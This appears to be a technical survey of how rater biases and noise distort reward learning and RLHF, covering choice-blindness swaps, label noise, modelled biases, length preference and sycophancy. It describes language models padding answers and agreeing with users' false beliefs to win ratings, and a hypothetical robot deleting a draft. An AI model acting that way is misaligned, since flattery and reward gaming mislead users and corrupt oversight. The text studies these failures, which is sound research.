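*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) studied whether raters notice when someone else reverses their choice. The method comes from a 2005 experiment in which people chose between photographs of faces. When the researchers secretly swapped the chosen face for the other one, people missed 87 percent of the swaps and often explained why they liked the face they had rejected.

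Wu recruited 50 people through the crowdsourcing site Prolific. Each compared 20 pairs of answers from HH-RLHF, a public set of comparisons from Anthropic. After some choices, Wu showed the rater a single answer, told her she had selected it, and asked her to explain why. Four times per person, it was the answer she had rejected. Raters objected to only 18 of the 200 swaps, so 91 percent went undetected. One rater had picked an explanation of how Lucifer came to be associated with the planet Venus, then praised the accuracy of the other answer, which said that Lucifer was a planet.

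However, the swaps took place after the raters had made their choices, so 91 percent is not a rate of wrong labels. Wu also didn't ask them to compare the same answers again, leaving that test to future work, so the experiment tests the stability of rewards only indirectly. A rater with a firm preference might miss a swap because she had forgotten which text she picked, or she might notice it and not bother to complain. In 34.5 percent of swaps, the rater's explanation matched the answer she had originally chosen. It matched the swapped answer in only 21 percent, and most of the remaining explanations were too vague to match either. The results give more reason to distrust raters' written explanations than their choices.

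The raters' choices matched the existing HH-RLHF labels 56 percent of the time. Such low agreement between different raters suggests that many of the pairs were close or that people wanted different things from the responses.

Wu then studied how wrong labels affect a reward model by swapping the winner and loser in a random share of the training pairs. In a model with 86 million parameters, swapping 16 percent of the labels halved the average gap between the winner's and the loser's scores. In a model with 2 billion parameters, halving the gap required swapping 33 percent. The smaller model's accuracy on unaltered test pairs fell by only 0.9 percentage points with 10 percent of training labels swapped, and by 4.5 points with 30 percent.

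The Bradley–Terry formula largely explains why accuracy holds up when labels are randomly swapped. The swaps pull every choice probability towards one half, as in Xu and colleagues' model of flipped labels. If fewer than half of the labels are swapped, the better answer still wins more often, so the answers keep their order but the gap between their scores shrinks. Swapping 23.5 percent of labels halves a gap of 1, and swapping 15 percent halves a gap of 3. The smaller model's result is within this range, but the larger model withstood more swaps than the formula predicts. A developer who checks only how often the reward model picks the better answer could therefore miss a large loss of information about the size of the gaps.

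Random swaps are independent errors by design, so this experiment shows what happens when that assumption holds. Wu also swapped the labels on the 30 percent of pairs with the smallest gaps, which nearly destroyed the signal, and separately on the 30 percent with the largest gaps, which left it mostly intact. Wu attributes this to close pairs contributing most to training. But under the formula, a reversed label on an easy pair is less likely and should change the scores more, so it would be worth repeating the experiment before relying on this result.

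### Could a richer noise model absorb the inconsistencies?

Ghafouri and colleagues agree that researchers already have models for handling inconsistent raters, such as a Bradley–Terry model with a separate reliability for each rater and extra terms for particular items. But they argue that different kinds of answer need different treatment. A non-attitude contains no information about values, so developers should drop it or give it less weight. A constructed preference contains information only about the wording and setting in which the rater gave it. They also argue that noise models are poorly suited to errors that lean towards permissiveness.

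For comparisons, the objection is stronger than this reply suggests. If a rater has no preference between two poems and picks one at random, the plain Bradley–Terry model scores them as equally good, which is reasonable. Her answers waste money but do not distort the rewards, unless something like position on the screen decides her choice. The thresholds that account for severe raters can also account for permissive ones. Ghafouri and colleagues themselves accept that if someone picks A in 75 percent of contexts, it can be reasonable to treat this as a weak preference and train on it.

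The reply is more convincing for wording effects like the one on the reactor prompts. A model could include a term for wording, but the developer would need ratings of the same request in several wordings to estimate it. To learn whether a rater's answers change from one day to the next, the developer would also need the same rater to judge the same pair on different days. Most preference datasets contain neither kind of repetition, so adding parameters to the model would not be enough.

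Repeats would be fairly cheap to collect. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest having each rater repeat 5 to 8 percent of her items, with at least 20 other items in between. In their example, five raters score 2,000 items each at 50 cents an item, and repeating 5 percent adds $250 to a budget of $5,000. Each rater would then have 100 repeats, and her agreement with herself would have a standard error of about 4 or 5 percentage points. With 15 to 20 repeats, the minimum they recommend, the standard error would be about 10 points, which is precise enough to spot someone answering at random but not to rank careful raters. You also can't use repeats to identify a rater who reads "helpful" differently from everyone else, because she may be perfectly consistent.

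## Errors that go in one direction

A rater can be consistently wrong. Suppose a programmer asks a chatbot to fix a bug, and a rater compares two answers. Answer A is a quick patch worth 3 points today and nothing later. Answer B is a proper repair worth 1 point today and 4 points over the following months. If the rater thought it through, she would want B, which is worth 5 points in total. But she counts later benefits at a quarter of their value, so B feels worth only 2 points. At β = 1, she picks A 73 percent of the time.

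An analyst who assumes noisy rationality will conclude that the patch is better by 1 point, when the repair is better by 2. Collecting more choices reduces the standard error of the estimated gap, from 0.23 after 100 choices to 0.023 after 10,000, but the estimate still settles 3 points from the truth. If raters only made random slips, they would still choose the better answer more often, but short-sightedness pushes every choice towards the patch. Hiring more raters helps only if some of them look further ahead. Assuming a different β doesn't help either, because it changes the size of the inferred gap but not its direction.

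Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of AI, has argued that raters' errors are predictable, so whatever best predicts their ratings must predict their errors too. In *On the lethality of biased human reward ratings*, an online forum dialogue, one participant asks why it would be a catastrophe if a reward model were slightly off in a predictable direction. The other answers that errors would be tolerable if they were small everywhere, but that in many situations ratings are very far from what people want. In one of his examples, he spends 95 percent of a day at a theme park waiting in line, but the lines make up only about 30 percent of his memory of it. If he rated such days from memory, he would rate them too highly every time.

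### How a known bias can help

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, studied what such errors do to reward inference. They simulated the people, so they knew the true rewards. A perfect planner's behaviour follows from an equation for the value of being in a situation $s$:

$$V(s)=\max_a \sum_{s'} P(s'\mid s,a)\,\big(r(s,a,s')+\gamma V(s')\big)$$

For each action $a$, the planner adds the immediate reward to the value of the situation $s'$ that follows and averages over the possible outcomes. It then takes the action with the highest average. The discount γ makes later rewards count slightly less. Chan and colleagues created each bias by changing one part of this equation.

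| Bias | Change to the equation |
|---|---|
| Noisy rationality | An average weighted towards better actions replaces the maximum |
| Illusion of control | Likely outcomes seem more certain than they are |
| Optimism or pessimism | Good outcomes seem more likely, or less likely, than they are |
| Prospect bias | Large rewards count for less than their size, and losses weigh differently from gains |
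| Extremal bias | The most intense moment counts instead of the sum of all moments |
| Short-sightedness | γ is much smaller, or planning stops after a few steps |
| Hyperbolic discounting | Value falls steeply over the near future and slowly after that |

Chan and colleagues had a simulated robot watch people act in small random worlds and use Bayes' rule to assign probabilities to 64 candidate reward functions. The robot had an exact model of each person's bias. They scored it by log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the true reward function, so lower is better. A robot that has learned nothing gives each candidate a probability of 1/64, for a log loss of 4.16.

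The researchers expected the robot to learn most from perfect planners. But with enough data, it learned more from biased planners at one or more strengths of every bias except prospect bias. A certain degree of optimism worked best. Extreme strengths mostly made inference worse. The researchers also picked the best strength of each bias after seeing the results, so the experiment shows that a bias can help, but not that it usually does.

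A person's behaviour reveals her reward only if she would have acted differently with another reward. In one of their grids, a reward of 4 lies beyond a hole in the ice and a smaller reward lies nearby. A perfect planner always makes the detour to the larger reward, so the robot can't tell whether the smaller one is worth 1 or nothing. A planner who looks only five steps ahead goes for the smaller reward only if it is worth 1. If the robot knows she is short-sighted, it can infer the value of the smaller reward from where she goes.

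Chan and colleagues found the same in a driving simulation, where a driver merges between two cars and has one of four levels of preference for speed. Drivers who planned seven steps ahead merged in the same way whatever their preference, so the robot inferring that preference had a log loss of 1.383, barely better than the 1.386 it would get by guessing evenly among the four. When drivers planned only three steps ahead, those who cared enough about speed went off the road to overtake the car in front. The robot's log loss fell to 0.69, about what it would get by giving the true preference a probability of 50 percent instead of 25.

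### The cost of mistaking bias for noise

The robot in these experiments had the right model of the person. Chan and colleagues then made it assume that everyone was noisily rational with β = 10. This assumption did far more damage than the biases had, and the robot would sometimes have done better by ignoring the person and keeping its starting beliefs.

In a grid with a small reward nearby and a larger one further off, a short-sighted person walks to the near one because she never looks as far as the other. A robot that knows this learns nothing about the far reward from her walk. If the robot instead assumes noisy rationality, it takes her to have weighed both rewards and infers that the far one can't be much better. The wrong model therefore gives the robot a false belief, when the bias alone would only have left it uninformed. Log loss is very high when a confident belief is false. Suppose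 the robot starts with even odds between two hypotheses, for a log loss of 0.69, and sees one choice that points to the wrong one with a gap of 1. At β = 10, it now gives the truth a probability of 1 in 22,000, and its log loss is 10.

However, the robot doesn't need a perfect model. In many cases, when it assumed the right kind of bias at the wrong strength, it did much better than when it assumed noisy rationality. It also did better when it confused the two versions of short-sightedness, heavy discounting and planning only a few steps ahead.

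These results seem to conflict with those of Ghosal and colleagues, whose robot coped fairly well with short-sightedness and extremal bias once it had measured β. Several differences between the studies explain this. Chan and colleagues fixed β at 10, which treats a person as very reliable, whereas a measured β falls when someone chooses badly. At β = 0.2, the misleading choice above would leave the truth with a probability of 45 percent, a log loss of only 0.80. Ghosal and colleagues also measured regret, which can stay low even when a robot misjudges many rewards, because it can still take a good path. Their biased people also made random errors, which a noise term can describe, while most of those in Chan and colleagues' study followed their biased plans exactly.

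A low β protects against a one-sided error only while there is little data. Ghosal and colleagues' robot had little, inferring each reward from five pieces of feedback. At β = 0.2, five misleading choices of the kind above reduce the probability of the truth from 50 to 27 percent, but a hundred such choices reduce it to about 1 in 500 million.

### Modelling the bias

In the mid-2010s, Owain Evans, Andreas Stuhlmüller and Noah Goodman wrote specific biases directly into the choice model. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues explain one of these biases, hyperbolic discounting, in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (2019). Offered $100 in 30 days or $110 in 31 days, people typically choose the $110. But when the 30 days are up, some of them choose $100 now over $110 tomorrow.

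Dividing an amount by $1 + kd$, where $d$ is the delay in days, produces this reversal. At $k$ = 0.2, $110 tomorrow feels like about $92, so the person prefers $100 now. But $110 in 31 days feels like $15.28 and $100 in 30 days feels like $14.29, so the person prefers the $110. The robot can keep Bayes' rule and the exponential formula, and replace each option's reward with its value to the person at the time of the choice.

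The model must also specify whether people foresee their own reversals. In a grid used by Shah and colleagues, a naive person sets out for a large reward, passes a smaller one and gives in to it. A sophisticated person knows she would give in, so she takes a longer and more dangerous route to avoid passing the smaller reward. A robot that assumes noisy rationality might infer from her detour that she dislikes that reward.

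Using the wrong model of a person's bias can be as misleading as using none. Shah and colleagues describe a graduate student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline after several late nights. She underestimated the work, but a robot that attributes her behaviour to hyperbolic discounting might conclude that she enjoys writing late at night, and delete her draft so that she can write it again.

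### Learning the bias from data

Nobody can list every bias in advance, so Shah and colleagues tried to learn people's biases from their behaviour. They modelled behaviour as the result of a reward and a planner, the procedure that turns the reward into actions. If both are unknown, observing behaviour alone isn't enough to separate them. For example, someone who perfectly maximises a reward behaves exactly like someone who perfectly minimises the opposite reward.

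They tried two ways around this. The first learned the planner from tasks with known rewards, then used it to infer rewards on other tasks. The second assumed that people are close to error-free, so it started with a planner trained on error-free behaviour, then adjusted the planner and the rewards together. Both used a neural network as the planner.

Shah and colleagues simulated twelve kinds of demonstrator, including hyperbolic discounters, short-sighted planners, and overconfident and underconfident demonstrators, each with and without noise. They measured how much of the available reward the robot would obtain by acting on the reward function it had inferred.

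| What the robot did | Average share of the available reward |
|---|---|
| Assumed no errors | 67.0% |
| Assumed noisy rationality | 79.7% |
| Learned the planner from tasks with known rewards | 89.5% |
| Learned planner and rewards together | 86.4% |
| The same, without the error-free starting point | 2.6% |

The last row shows that learning fails if nothing ties the planner to sensible behaviour. Even the successful methods lost performance by using a neural network, which plans only approximately. When the demonstrator made no errors, an exact planner obtained 98 percent and the learned planners about 87 percent. Shah and colleagues conclude that this loss is much larger than the benefit of learning the bias.

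The detailed results are more favourable to learning. The exact planner, which assumed that the demonstrator makes no errors, obtained 88 to 99 percent with demonstrators who were biased but not noisy, but only 9 percent with one who was noisily rational. Its average was 72 percent. It did better than learning for some demonstrators and far worse for others. The study involved no real people, and each demonstrator's bias was the same on all tasks, which the researchers acknowledge is a strong assumption.

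### Habits

Some errors repeat because people form habits. Laidlaw and Dragan (2022), in *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution*, describe a commuter who can take three routes to work. Route B is the best, but she has taken route A four days in a row. Suppose a robot predicting her route knows that the rewards for A, B and C are 1, 2 and 0. At β = 1, noisy rationality gives route A a probability of 24 percent on both the first day and the fifth, because it treats each day's choice as independent.

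Laidlaw and Dragan apply the exponential to policies instead. A policy π is a complete rule for what to do in each situation, and its probability depends on the total reward $J(\pi)$ that it can be expected to earn:

$$P(\pi) \propto e^{\beta J(\pi)}$$

The commuter in effect picks a policy once, most likely a good one, and then follows it. Each day she takes route A is evidence about her policy, so the robot comes to predict route A. There are infinitely many policies, so the researchers approximate them with a neural network that takes a list of random numbers as an extra input. Each list produces a different policy, and the robot works out which lists fit what the person has done so far.

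In Overcooked, a game in which two players cook and deliver soup, the model predicted real players' moves much better than noisy rationality did. It did about as well as a model that imitates recorded play, which needed far more data. It also adapted to a player within a single game of less than three minutes.

All this assumes that the robot knows the reward. If it doesn't, it can't tell whether the commuter took route A for four days out of habit or because she likes the view. Laidlaw and Dragan hope their model will also improve inference of the reward from choices. There is reason to expect this, because the model doesn't count each repetition of a habit as new evidence, though it can't correct a bad habit. Suppose either A or B is better by 1, and β is 1. Four independent choices of A make the odds 55 to 1 that A is better. If the commuter chose once and then kept to her choice, the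 odds are only 2.7 to 1, however long the robot watches.

### Options the person never considered

A person may also choose well from fewer options than the robot thinks she had. Freedman and colleagues give the example of a shopper who notices only an expensive pack of peanuts in flashy packaging, and buys it. A robot that assumes she also considered the cheaper pack next to it, which contains more peanuts, will infer that she likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

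The experiments tested such mistakes in grids with patches of lava. The simulated people always chose the best path they had considered, so any loss came from the robot's wrong list of the paths they considered. The table shows how much true reward the robot lost compared with one that had the right list.

| Where the best path was | Robot's list compared with the person's | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
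| On both lists | Missing some paths | 0.04 |
| On both lists | Containing extra paths | −0.04 |
| On both lists | Partly different | −0.001 |
| Only on the robot's list | Containing extra paths | 0.23 |
| Only on the robot's list | Partly different | 2.06 |

In every row the median loss was zero, because the robot's beliefs usually didn't shift enough to change its path. The first two rows show opposite mistakes. If the robot and the person swap lists, the person still picks the same path, so the loss from one mistake equals the gain from the other.

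In the last row, the person's path can be the worst on the robot's list. Suppose she considered only two bad paths and chose the one with slightly less lava. If the robot's list contains that path and several better ones, but not the one she rejected, the robot infers that she likes lava. In one such case, the loss was 24.7. Freedman and colleagues therefore suggest giving the robot a long list, which is more likely to include a path worse than the one the person chose.

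Most of the lists were random, but people don't overlook options at random. In a more realistic test, the person considered only paths that end at the goal, while the robot's list included one that avoided the lava altogether and stopped elsewhere, and the robot lost 0.67. This problem is less serious for raters who compare two chatbot answers, because both are on the screen, unless they stop reading one halfway.

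### A separate β for each comparison

Other researchers keep noisy rationality but let β vary. In *Boltzmann State-Dependent Rationality*, Lerner (2024) makes β depend on the person's situation. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* lowers β for each choice that a bias probably influenced.

The Linda problem is the best-known example of this kind of bias. People read about a woman who studied philosophy and cares about discrimination, then judge whether she is more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. Most choose the second, which cannot be more likely because every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller.

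In the proposed method, a language model acts as judge. It reads the question, the answers and the rater's choice, and estimates the probability $D_i$ that a bias influenced choice $i$. The value of β for that choice is

$$\beta_i = \sigma\big(k(\tau - D_i)\big)$$

where τ is a threshold and $k$ sets how sharply β falls around it. In the main experiment τ was 0.4 and $k$ was 30, so β is 0.998 when $D_i$ is 0.2, exactly one half when it is 0.4, and 0.002 when it is 0.6.

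This β goes into the usual training loss, $-\log \sigma(\beta_i g_i)$, where $g_i$ is the winner's score minus the loser's. Each training step then widens the gap in proportion to

$$\beta_i\,\big(1-\sigma(\beta_i g_i)\big)$$

When the two scores are equal, the adjustment is half of β, so a choice with $D_i$ = 0.6 has about 1/400 of the influence of one with $D_i$ = 0.2. Between the extremes, a lower β can mean more influence. If the winner is already ahead by 3, the adjustment is 0.09 at β = 0.5 and 0.05 at β = 1, because a lower β requires a larger gap to explain the same choice. With $k$ = 30, this affects only choices with $D_i$ between about 0.3 and 0.5. The rest have almost full influence or almost none.

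The researchers tested the method on questions designed to trigger 29 kinds of bias, each question with a correct answer and a biased one. For every question, the training data recorded the biased answer as the winner three times and the correct answer once. They trained a reward model on these records, used it to train a language model with 7 billion parameters, and tested the language model on new questions. It chose the correct answer 42.4 percent of the time before this training and 67.6 percent after. When they instead fixed β at 1, or at any other value they tried, the trained model chose the correct answer less than 2 percent of the time.

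Labels that were right a quarter of the time produced a system that was right less than 2 percent of the time. The reward model learned to score biased answers higher, and reinforcement learning then favours the higher-scoring answer nearly every time, whether it won 75 or 95 percent of the comparisons. A fixed β can't prevent this, since it only rescales the scores.

| Correct labels to biased labels | Correct answers with β = 1 | Correct answers with β set per comparison |
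|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1 | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| 1 to 3 | 1.8% | 67.6% |
| 1 to 5 | 1.8% | 53.5% |

The method works less well as correct labels become rarer. Because β is never negative here, the method can ignore a biased choice but can't treat it as evidence against the chosen option. It therefore learns the right answers only from the minority of choices that were correct. If all raters shared a bias and always followed it, the method would have no correct choices to learn from.

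### How far the result carries

The researchers, not raters, generated these labels by marking the biased answer as the winner in a fixed share of the pairs. The experiment therefore tests whether the method can filter out deliberately added errors. It doesn't show how often real raters make such errors, or how well a judge would spot them among ordinary disagreements. The language model's answers were also just A or B, which are far easier to judge than two long answers about a medical symptom.

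The researchers used some of the datasets' correct answers to set up the method. They chose τ and $k$ by how well these separated correct choices from biased ones. They also used 20 labelled examples of each bias to find where the judge's scores tended to point the wrong way, and then reversed those scores. A developer with ordinary comparisons would have to create labelled examples first, which is impossible for many questions.

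The gains depended heavily on how well the judge could identify biased answers. For the 21 biases where it did so more than 85 percent of the time, accuracy rose by more than 80 percentage points compared with a fixed β. For the four where it did little better than chance, accuracy rose by at most 1 point. The judge also had to assess the rater's choice, not just the question. Lowering β whenever a question seemed likely to trigger a bias, whichever answer the rater had picked, reduced the influence of correct and biased choices alike. When this was tried on a smaller set of 205 questions, accuracy was 9.4 percent, about the same as with a fixed β.

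There is some evidence that the benefits extend further. A second language model improved from 45.8 to 60.0 percent, and the training did not significantly reduce the first model's score on a general test of truthfulness. On the smaller set of questions, accuracy was 49.2 percent, compared with 9 to 10 percent for fixed β. But the test included only 21 of those questions, and the improvement over the untrained model was not statistically significant.

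### Who decides what counts as an error

The researchers acknowledge the moral objection that using a language model to overrule people's stated preferences risks paternalism. They reply that they reinterpret choices only in situations where decades of psychological experiments have found that people choose less rationally. They add that a chatbot should not pass on the biases in those choices to users, who may accept its answers with little questioning.

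This reply works for the Linda problem, which has a logically correct answer that most people accept once someone explains it. But the formula doesn't limit the method to such cases. The judge scores every comparison it receives, so any limit must come from the developer's choice of data or the judge's restraint. If the judge mistook an unusual taste for a bias, the method would discount the preferences of raters who had that taste.

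Some recognized biases may not be errors. Suppose a rater turns down an even chance of winning $120 or losing $100. She may be overreacting to the possible loss, or she may mind losing money more than she enjoys winning it. Chan and colleagues point out that their prospect bias, which includes this aversion to losses, is equivalent to planning perfectly for a different reward. Her choices would be the same under either explanation, so neither a judge nor a better choice model could determine from them whether to correct her or do as she asks.

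## Factors the assumed objective leaves out

A person who turns down a fair bet makes no mistake if avoiding losses is part of what she wants. In that case, a reward function that counts only dollars is incomplete. Similarly, when a developer wants to know which of two chatbot answers is more accurate, the rater may care about accuracy but also like long answers, or answers that agree with her. These other preferences are omitted factors, which affect her choice but don't appear in the assumed objective.

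Let $r(c)$ be the reward the developer wants to infer for option $c$, and let $z(c)$ be what the omitted factor is worth to the rater, in the same units. Her utility is then

$$u(c) = r(c) + z(c) + \varepsilon(c)$$

where ε is the random noise from McFadden's account. If $\Delta r$ and $\Delta z$ are the differences between A and B, she picks A with probability $\sigma(\beta(\Delta r + \Delta z))$. The harm this does depends on how $\Delta z$ is related to $\Delta r$. In the examples below, her true β is 1.

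### A factor unrelated to reward

Suppose $z$ is how well a goldfish poem suits the rater's mood. Her mood sometimes favours poem A and sometimes poem B, and on average it favours neither. If $\Delta z$ follows a bell curve with mean zero and standard deviation $s$, the share of choices that go to A is approximately

$$P(A \succ B) \approx \sigma\left(\frac{\beta\,\Delta r}{\sqrt{1+\pi\beta^2 s^2/8}}\right)$$

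This approximation works because the logistic curve is close to a normal curve, and adding independent normal noise to normal noise gives a wider one. At $s$ = 2 the square root is 1.60, so every gap appears to shrink to about 0.62 of its size. The table gives exact values, which differ slightly.

| True gap | Better poem chosen, mood ignored | Better poem chosen, mood included | Apparent gap |
|---|---|---|---|
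| 0 | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| 1 | 73% | 65% | 0.61 |
| 3 | 95% | 87% | 1.90 |

An analyst who knows the true rewards will estimate the rater's β at about 0.62 instead of 1. One who doesn't know them and assumes β = 1 will infer rewards that are too close together. In both cases the better poem still wins more often, so the order doesn't change, but the analyst needs about two and a half times as many comparisons to measure a small gap equally well.

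The estimated gaps keep their relative sizes only if the factor varies equally for all pairs. Suppose mood matters a lot for poems, with $s$ = 4, and not at all for explanations of tax law. A gap of 1.5 between two poems will look like about 0.55, while a gap of 1 between two explanations will still look like 1. The analyst will wrongly conclude that the choice between the explanations matters more than the choice between the poems.

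### A factor that comes with the content

Suppose answer A is better by 1 because it is more accurate, but answer B is longer, and the rater values the extra length at 2. Her utility for B is higher by 1, so she picks B 73 percent of the time. The analyst infers that B is better by 1.

Her choices can't reveal that the analyst has inferred $r + z$ instead of $r$. Because $r + z$ predicts them perfectly, the model passes both held-out comparisons and the test with three options. Her β doesn't look low either, because she follows $r + z$ as closely as another rater with β = 1 would follow accuracy alone.

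A calibration task could reveal the problem only if it includes pairs in which length and accuracy conflict. An analyst who already knew that A was better by 1 would estimate β as −1 from this pair.

It may also be wrong to call the rater's preference for length a bias. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) acknowledges that people often favour detailed answers, which tend to be longer, and that users sometimes ask for long answers. If the rater wanted the detail, the developer was wrong to leave $z$ out of the objective.

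### A link that changes after the data are collected

The omitted factor may be partly related to reward. Suppose that each extra point of reward typically comes with $k$ points of the omitted factor, and that the rest of $\Delta z$ varies independently with standard deviation $s$. The β that an analyst would measure against the true reward is then approximately

$$\beta_{\text{measured}} \approx \frac{\beta\,(1+k)}{\sqrt{1+\pi\beta^2 s^2/8}}$$

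The mood example has $k$ = 0 and $s$ = 2, which gives 0.62. The accurate answer and the long one have $k$ = −2 and $s$ = 0, which gives −1.

Suppose a developer collects comparisons in which better answers are longer because they contain more detail, with $k$ = 1 and $s$ = 0. The measured β is 2, so the rater seems very reliable. The developer then trains a language model, which learns to pad weak answers. Among the new answers, longer ones tend to be worse, with $k$ = −0.5, and the rater's β against the true reward is now 0.5. If the rater picks one new answer over another 73 percent of the time, a developer who still assumes β = 2 will infer a reward gap of 0.5, when the true gap is 2. If $k$ falls below −1, the rater will usually pick the worse answer.

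Although the rater behaved the same way throughout, her measured β depended on both her behavior and the answers she was comparing, so a value estimated from one set of answers may be wrong for another.

The weight raters give to a factor can also change with the setting. *Same Words, Different Judgments* (2026) had people rate the same content as text and as audio, with about nine raters per item. Listeners were less sensitive than readers to answer length. They also explained their preferences more in terms of the user and less in terms of depth of content. A length correction estimated from written answers may therefore be too strong for a voice assistant.

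### Low β as an alarm

If an omitted factor can lower β, a robot might treat a low β as a sign that its objective is missing something. Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues built a robot arm that does this in *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (2018). In their example, the arm carries a cup too close to a person, who pushes it away. The robot's objective includes the cup's height above the table but not its distance from people. Her push happens to lower the cup a little, so an ordinary learning robot infers that she wants the cup closer to the table.

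Their robot checks whether the push was an efficient way to lower the cup. It finds the smallest push, $u^*$, that would have changed the features it knows about by the same amount, and compares this with her actual push, $u_H$:

$$\hat\beta = \frac{k}{2\,(\|u_H\|^2 - \|u^*\|^2)}$$

Here $k$ is the number of dimensions in which she can push (not the link between factor and reward above). In a simplified case with two dimensions, only the downward part of a push affects the cup's height. If she pushes 3 units down and half a unit sideways, $\hat\beta$ is 4, and she probably did want the cup lower. If she pushes 3 units down and 4 sideways, $\hat\beta$ is 0.06, and someone who only wanted the cup lower would not have put so much effort into pushing sideways.

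To learn which values of $\hat\beta$ count as low, the researchers asked 12 people to correct one feature of the arm's movement, such as its distance from the table or the angle of the cup. Afterwards they varied which features the robot knew about and calculated $\hat\beta$ for the recorded pushes. It was significantly higher when the robot knew about the feature the person was correcting (p = 0.0017). The robot uses these results to estimate the probability that a new push concerns something in its objective, and it learns less from the push when that probability is low.

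Another 12 people then corrected the arm while it was learning. In two tasks it carried the cup too high, and in two it held the cup at the wrong angle. The robot's objective included the relevant feature in one task of each kind. When the feature was missing, the robot that estimated β moved closer to the desired path than one with a fixed β (p = 0.001), and participants reported fewer unwanted changes to its behaviour (p = 0.0046). When the feature was included, there was no significant difference, though 12 people may be too few to detect a small one. The researchers had shown participants the path they should teach, so the study tests the β estimates with people who had a clear and simple aim.

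The alarm limits the damage because the robot stops drawing conclusions about the table, but the robot still doesn't learn that the person wants more space.

### False alarms and missed ones

*Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) extended the method to demonstrations. The robot's objective had three features: efficiency of movement, distance from the table and distance from a laptop. The robot used Bayes' rule to assign a probability to every combination of 19 feature weightings and nine values of β from 0.01 to 100. All the weightings had the same overall size, which fixed the scale of β.

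Twelve people guided a robot arm as it carried a cup of coffee. When they were asked to keep the arm away from a laptop, the robot inferred the correct weights with a high β from ten of the twelve demonstrations. When they were asked to keep the arm away from their own bodies, which the robot's objective did not cover, the robot found a low β for every weighting, as intended when the objective leaves out something people care about.

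The researchers repeated the second task with the person in a different position, where some of the paths that avoided the person also happened to avoid the laptop. From such a path, the robot inferred with a high β that the person cared about the laptop. This is the same mistake as inferring that a rater values accuracy when she values length, because the missing factor coincided with a feature the robot's model included. People followed the same instruction in both versions of the task, so whether a low β revealed the missing factor depended on where the person was.

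Other demonstrations in the repeated task took a direct route that ignored the laptop, and these did produce a low β. When the robot combined all 12 demonstrations, it still leaned towards avoiding the laptop as the explanation, but with less confidence than when people really had been avoiding it. Varied situations can therefore help, because a feature that stands in for the missing factor in one situation may not do so in another.

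Demonstrations can also look noisy when the objective leaves nothing out. The researchers asked people to keep the cup close to the table, which was one of the robot's features. The robot added up the cup's distance from the table at every moment, so the best path was to lower the cup at once and keep it there. Most people lowered it gradually, which seemed more natural, so single demonstrations looked noisy under the robot's model. The robot still recovered the right objective from all 12 together.

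A low β shows that a person's choices follow the assumed reward only loosely. She may be careless, she may care about something else, or the exponential formula may describe her errors badly. Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't tell whether a feature is missing or the choice model is wrong. A high β shows only that some reward function under consideration fits her choices well, so the objective may still be incomplete.

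Choices that look unreliable can be a warning that the assumed objective leaves something out. The warning gets weaker as the set of possible objectives grows, because some objective will then fit almost any behaviour. That is a serious limitation for language models. If a robot's objective has only three features and none can represent a wish for personal space, choices driven by that wish will fit poorly and look unreliable. A reward model takes the whole answer as input and can easily represent a taste for length or flattery, so it will learn the taste as part of the reward, and the choices will look perfectly reliable.

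### Length in human comparisons

In recent measurements, people tend to choose longer answers, but the strength of this tendency varies. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) finds that the chosen answers in a set of human preferences were slightly longer on average than the rejected ones. The difference was consistent, but length alone could not reliably separate chosen answers from rejected ones. Politeness and sentiment also had little influence on their own.

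*PRIMEAPE* (2026), a test of AI judges in several languages, reports a much larger figure. In Hindi, the language in which people favoured longer answers most often, those comparing answers for relevance preferred the longer one 85.6 percent of the time. If length were the only difference, this would imply a reward gap of about 1.8 at β = 1. But a longer answer may cover more of the question, so some of this preference is probably for relevance itself.

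Replacing human raters with AI judges doesn't remove the influence of answer length. In the same study, GPT-4o-mini favoured longer answers by 11.3 points more than people did, while Qwen2.5-7B favoured them by 1.9 points less. Comparisons that people rated as ties are the most informative, because quality gives little reason to prefer either answer. When an AI judge picked a winner in these comparisons, it chose the longer answer 68.7 percent of the time.

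A preference for length is most worrying when it leads raters to choose a longer answer over one that is better in an important way. *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026) fitted a Bradley–Terry model to pairwise preferences between answers to clinical cases. Preferred answers were systematically longer, and answers with higher Bradley–Terry scores tended to do worse on the safety-critical parts of a separate rubric. This pattern resembles the example of the accurate answer and the long one, although a correlation doesn't show that raters preferred the unsafe answers because they were longer.

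In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) prompted a language model to write answers to 30 legal tasks at three levels of quality. Practicing lawyers compared the answers in pairs, and about 67 percent of their judgments matched the intended order. Combining the judgments for each task recovered the order well, with an average rank correlation of 0.91. These results are evidence of good legal judgment only if the better answers didn't also look better in some superficial way. Yang and colleagues warn that raters can agree closely with one another while relying on surface cues that have little to do with quality.

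### Agreement with the user

Sycophancy is the tendency of language models to endorse a user's belief even when it is false. For example, a user writes, "Goldfish only remember things for three seconds, right?" One answer agrees, and another explains that this is a myth. Raters may prefer the first because it feels friendlier, or because they believe the myth too. Sycophancy depends on the user's belief as well as the answer, unlike length, so the same sentence can be sycophantic to one user and a correction to another.

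Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out how a taste for agreement gets from raters' choices into a language model. They start with pairs in which one answer agrees with a false belief and the other corrects it. For each pair they take the logarithm of the odds that raters choose the agreeing answer, and then they average:

$$B = \text{average of } \log\frac{P(\text{agreeing answer wins})}{P(\text{correcting answer wins})}$$

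If the Bradley–Terry model describes the raters correctly and data are unlimited, the reward model gives agreeing answers a higher average score exactly when $B$ is positive. If the Bradley–Terry model is wrong, a positive $B$ that is large compared with the model's errors on these pairs still guarantees the higher average score.

$B$ can be negative even when agreeing answers win most of the time. Suppose they win 60 percent of the time in nine pairs out of ten but only 1 percent of the time in the tenth, where agreeing would be absurd. They win 54 percent overall, yet $B$ is about −0.1, because the large negative log odds in the tenth pair outweigh the small positive log odds in the other nine.

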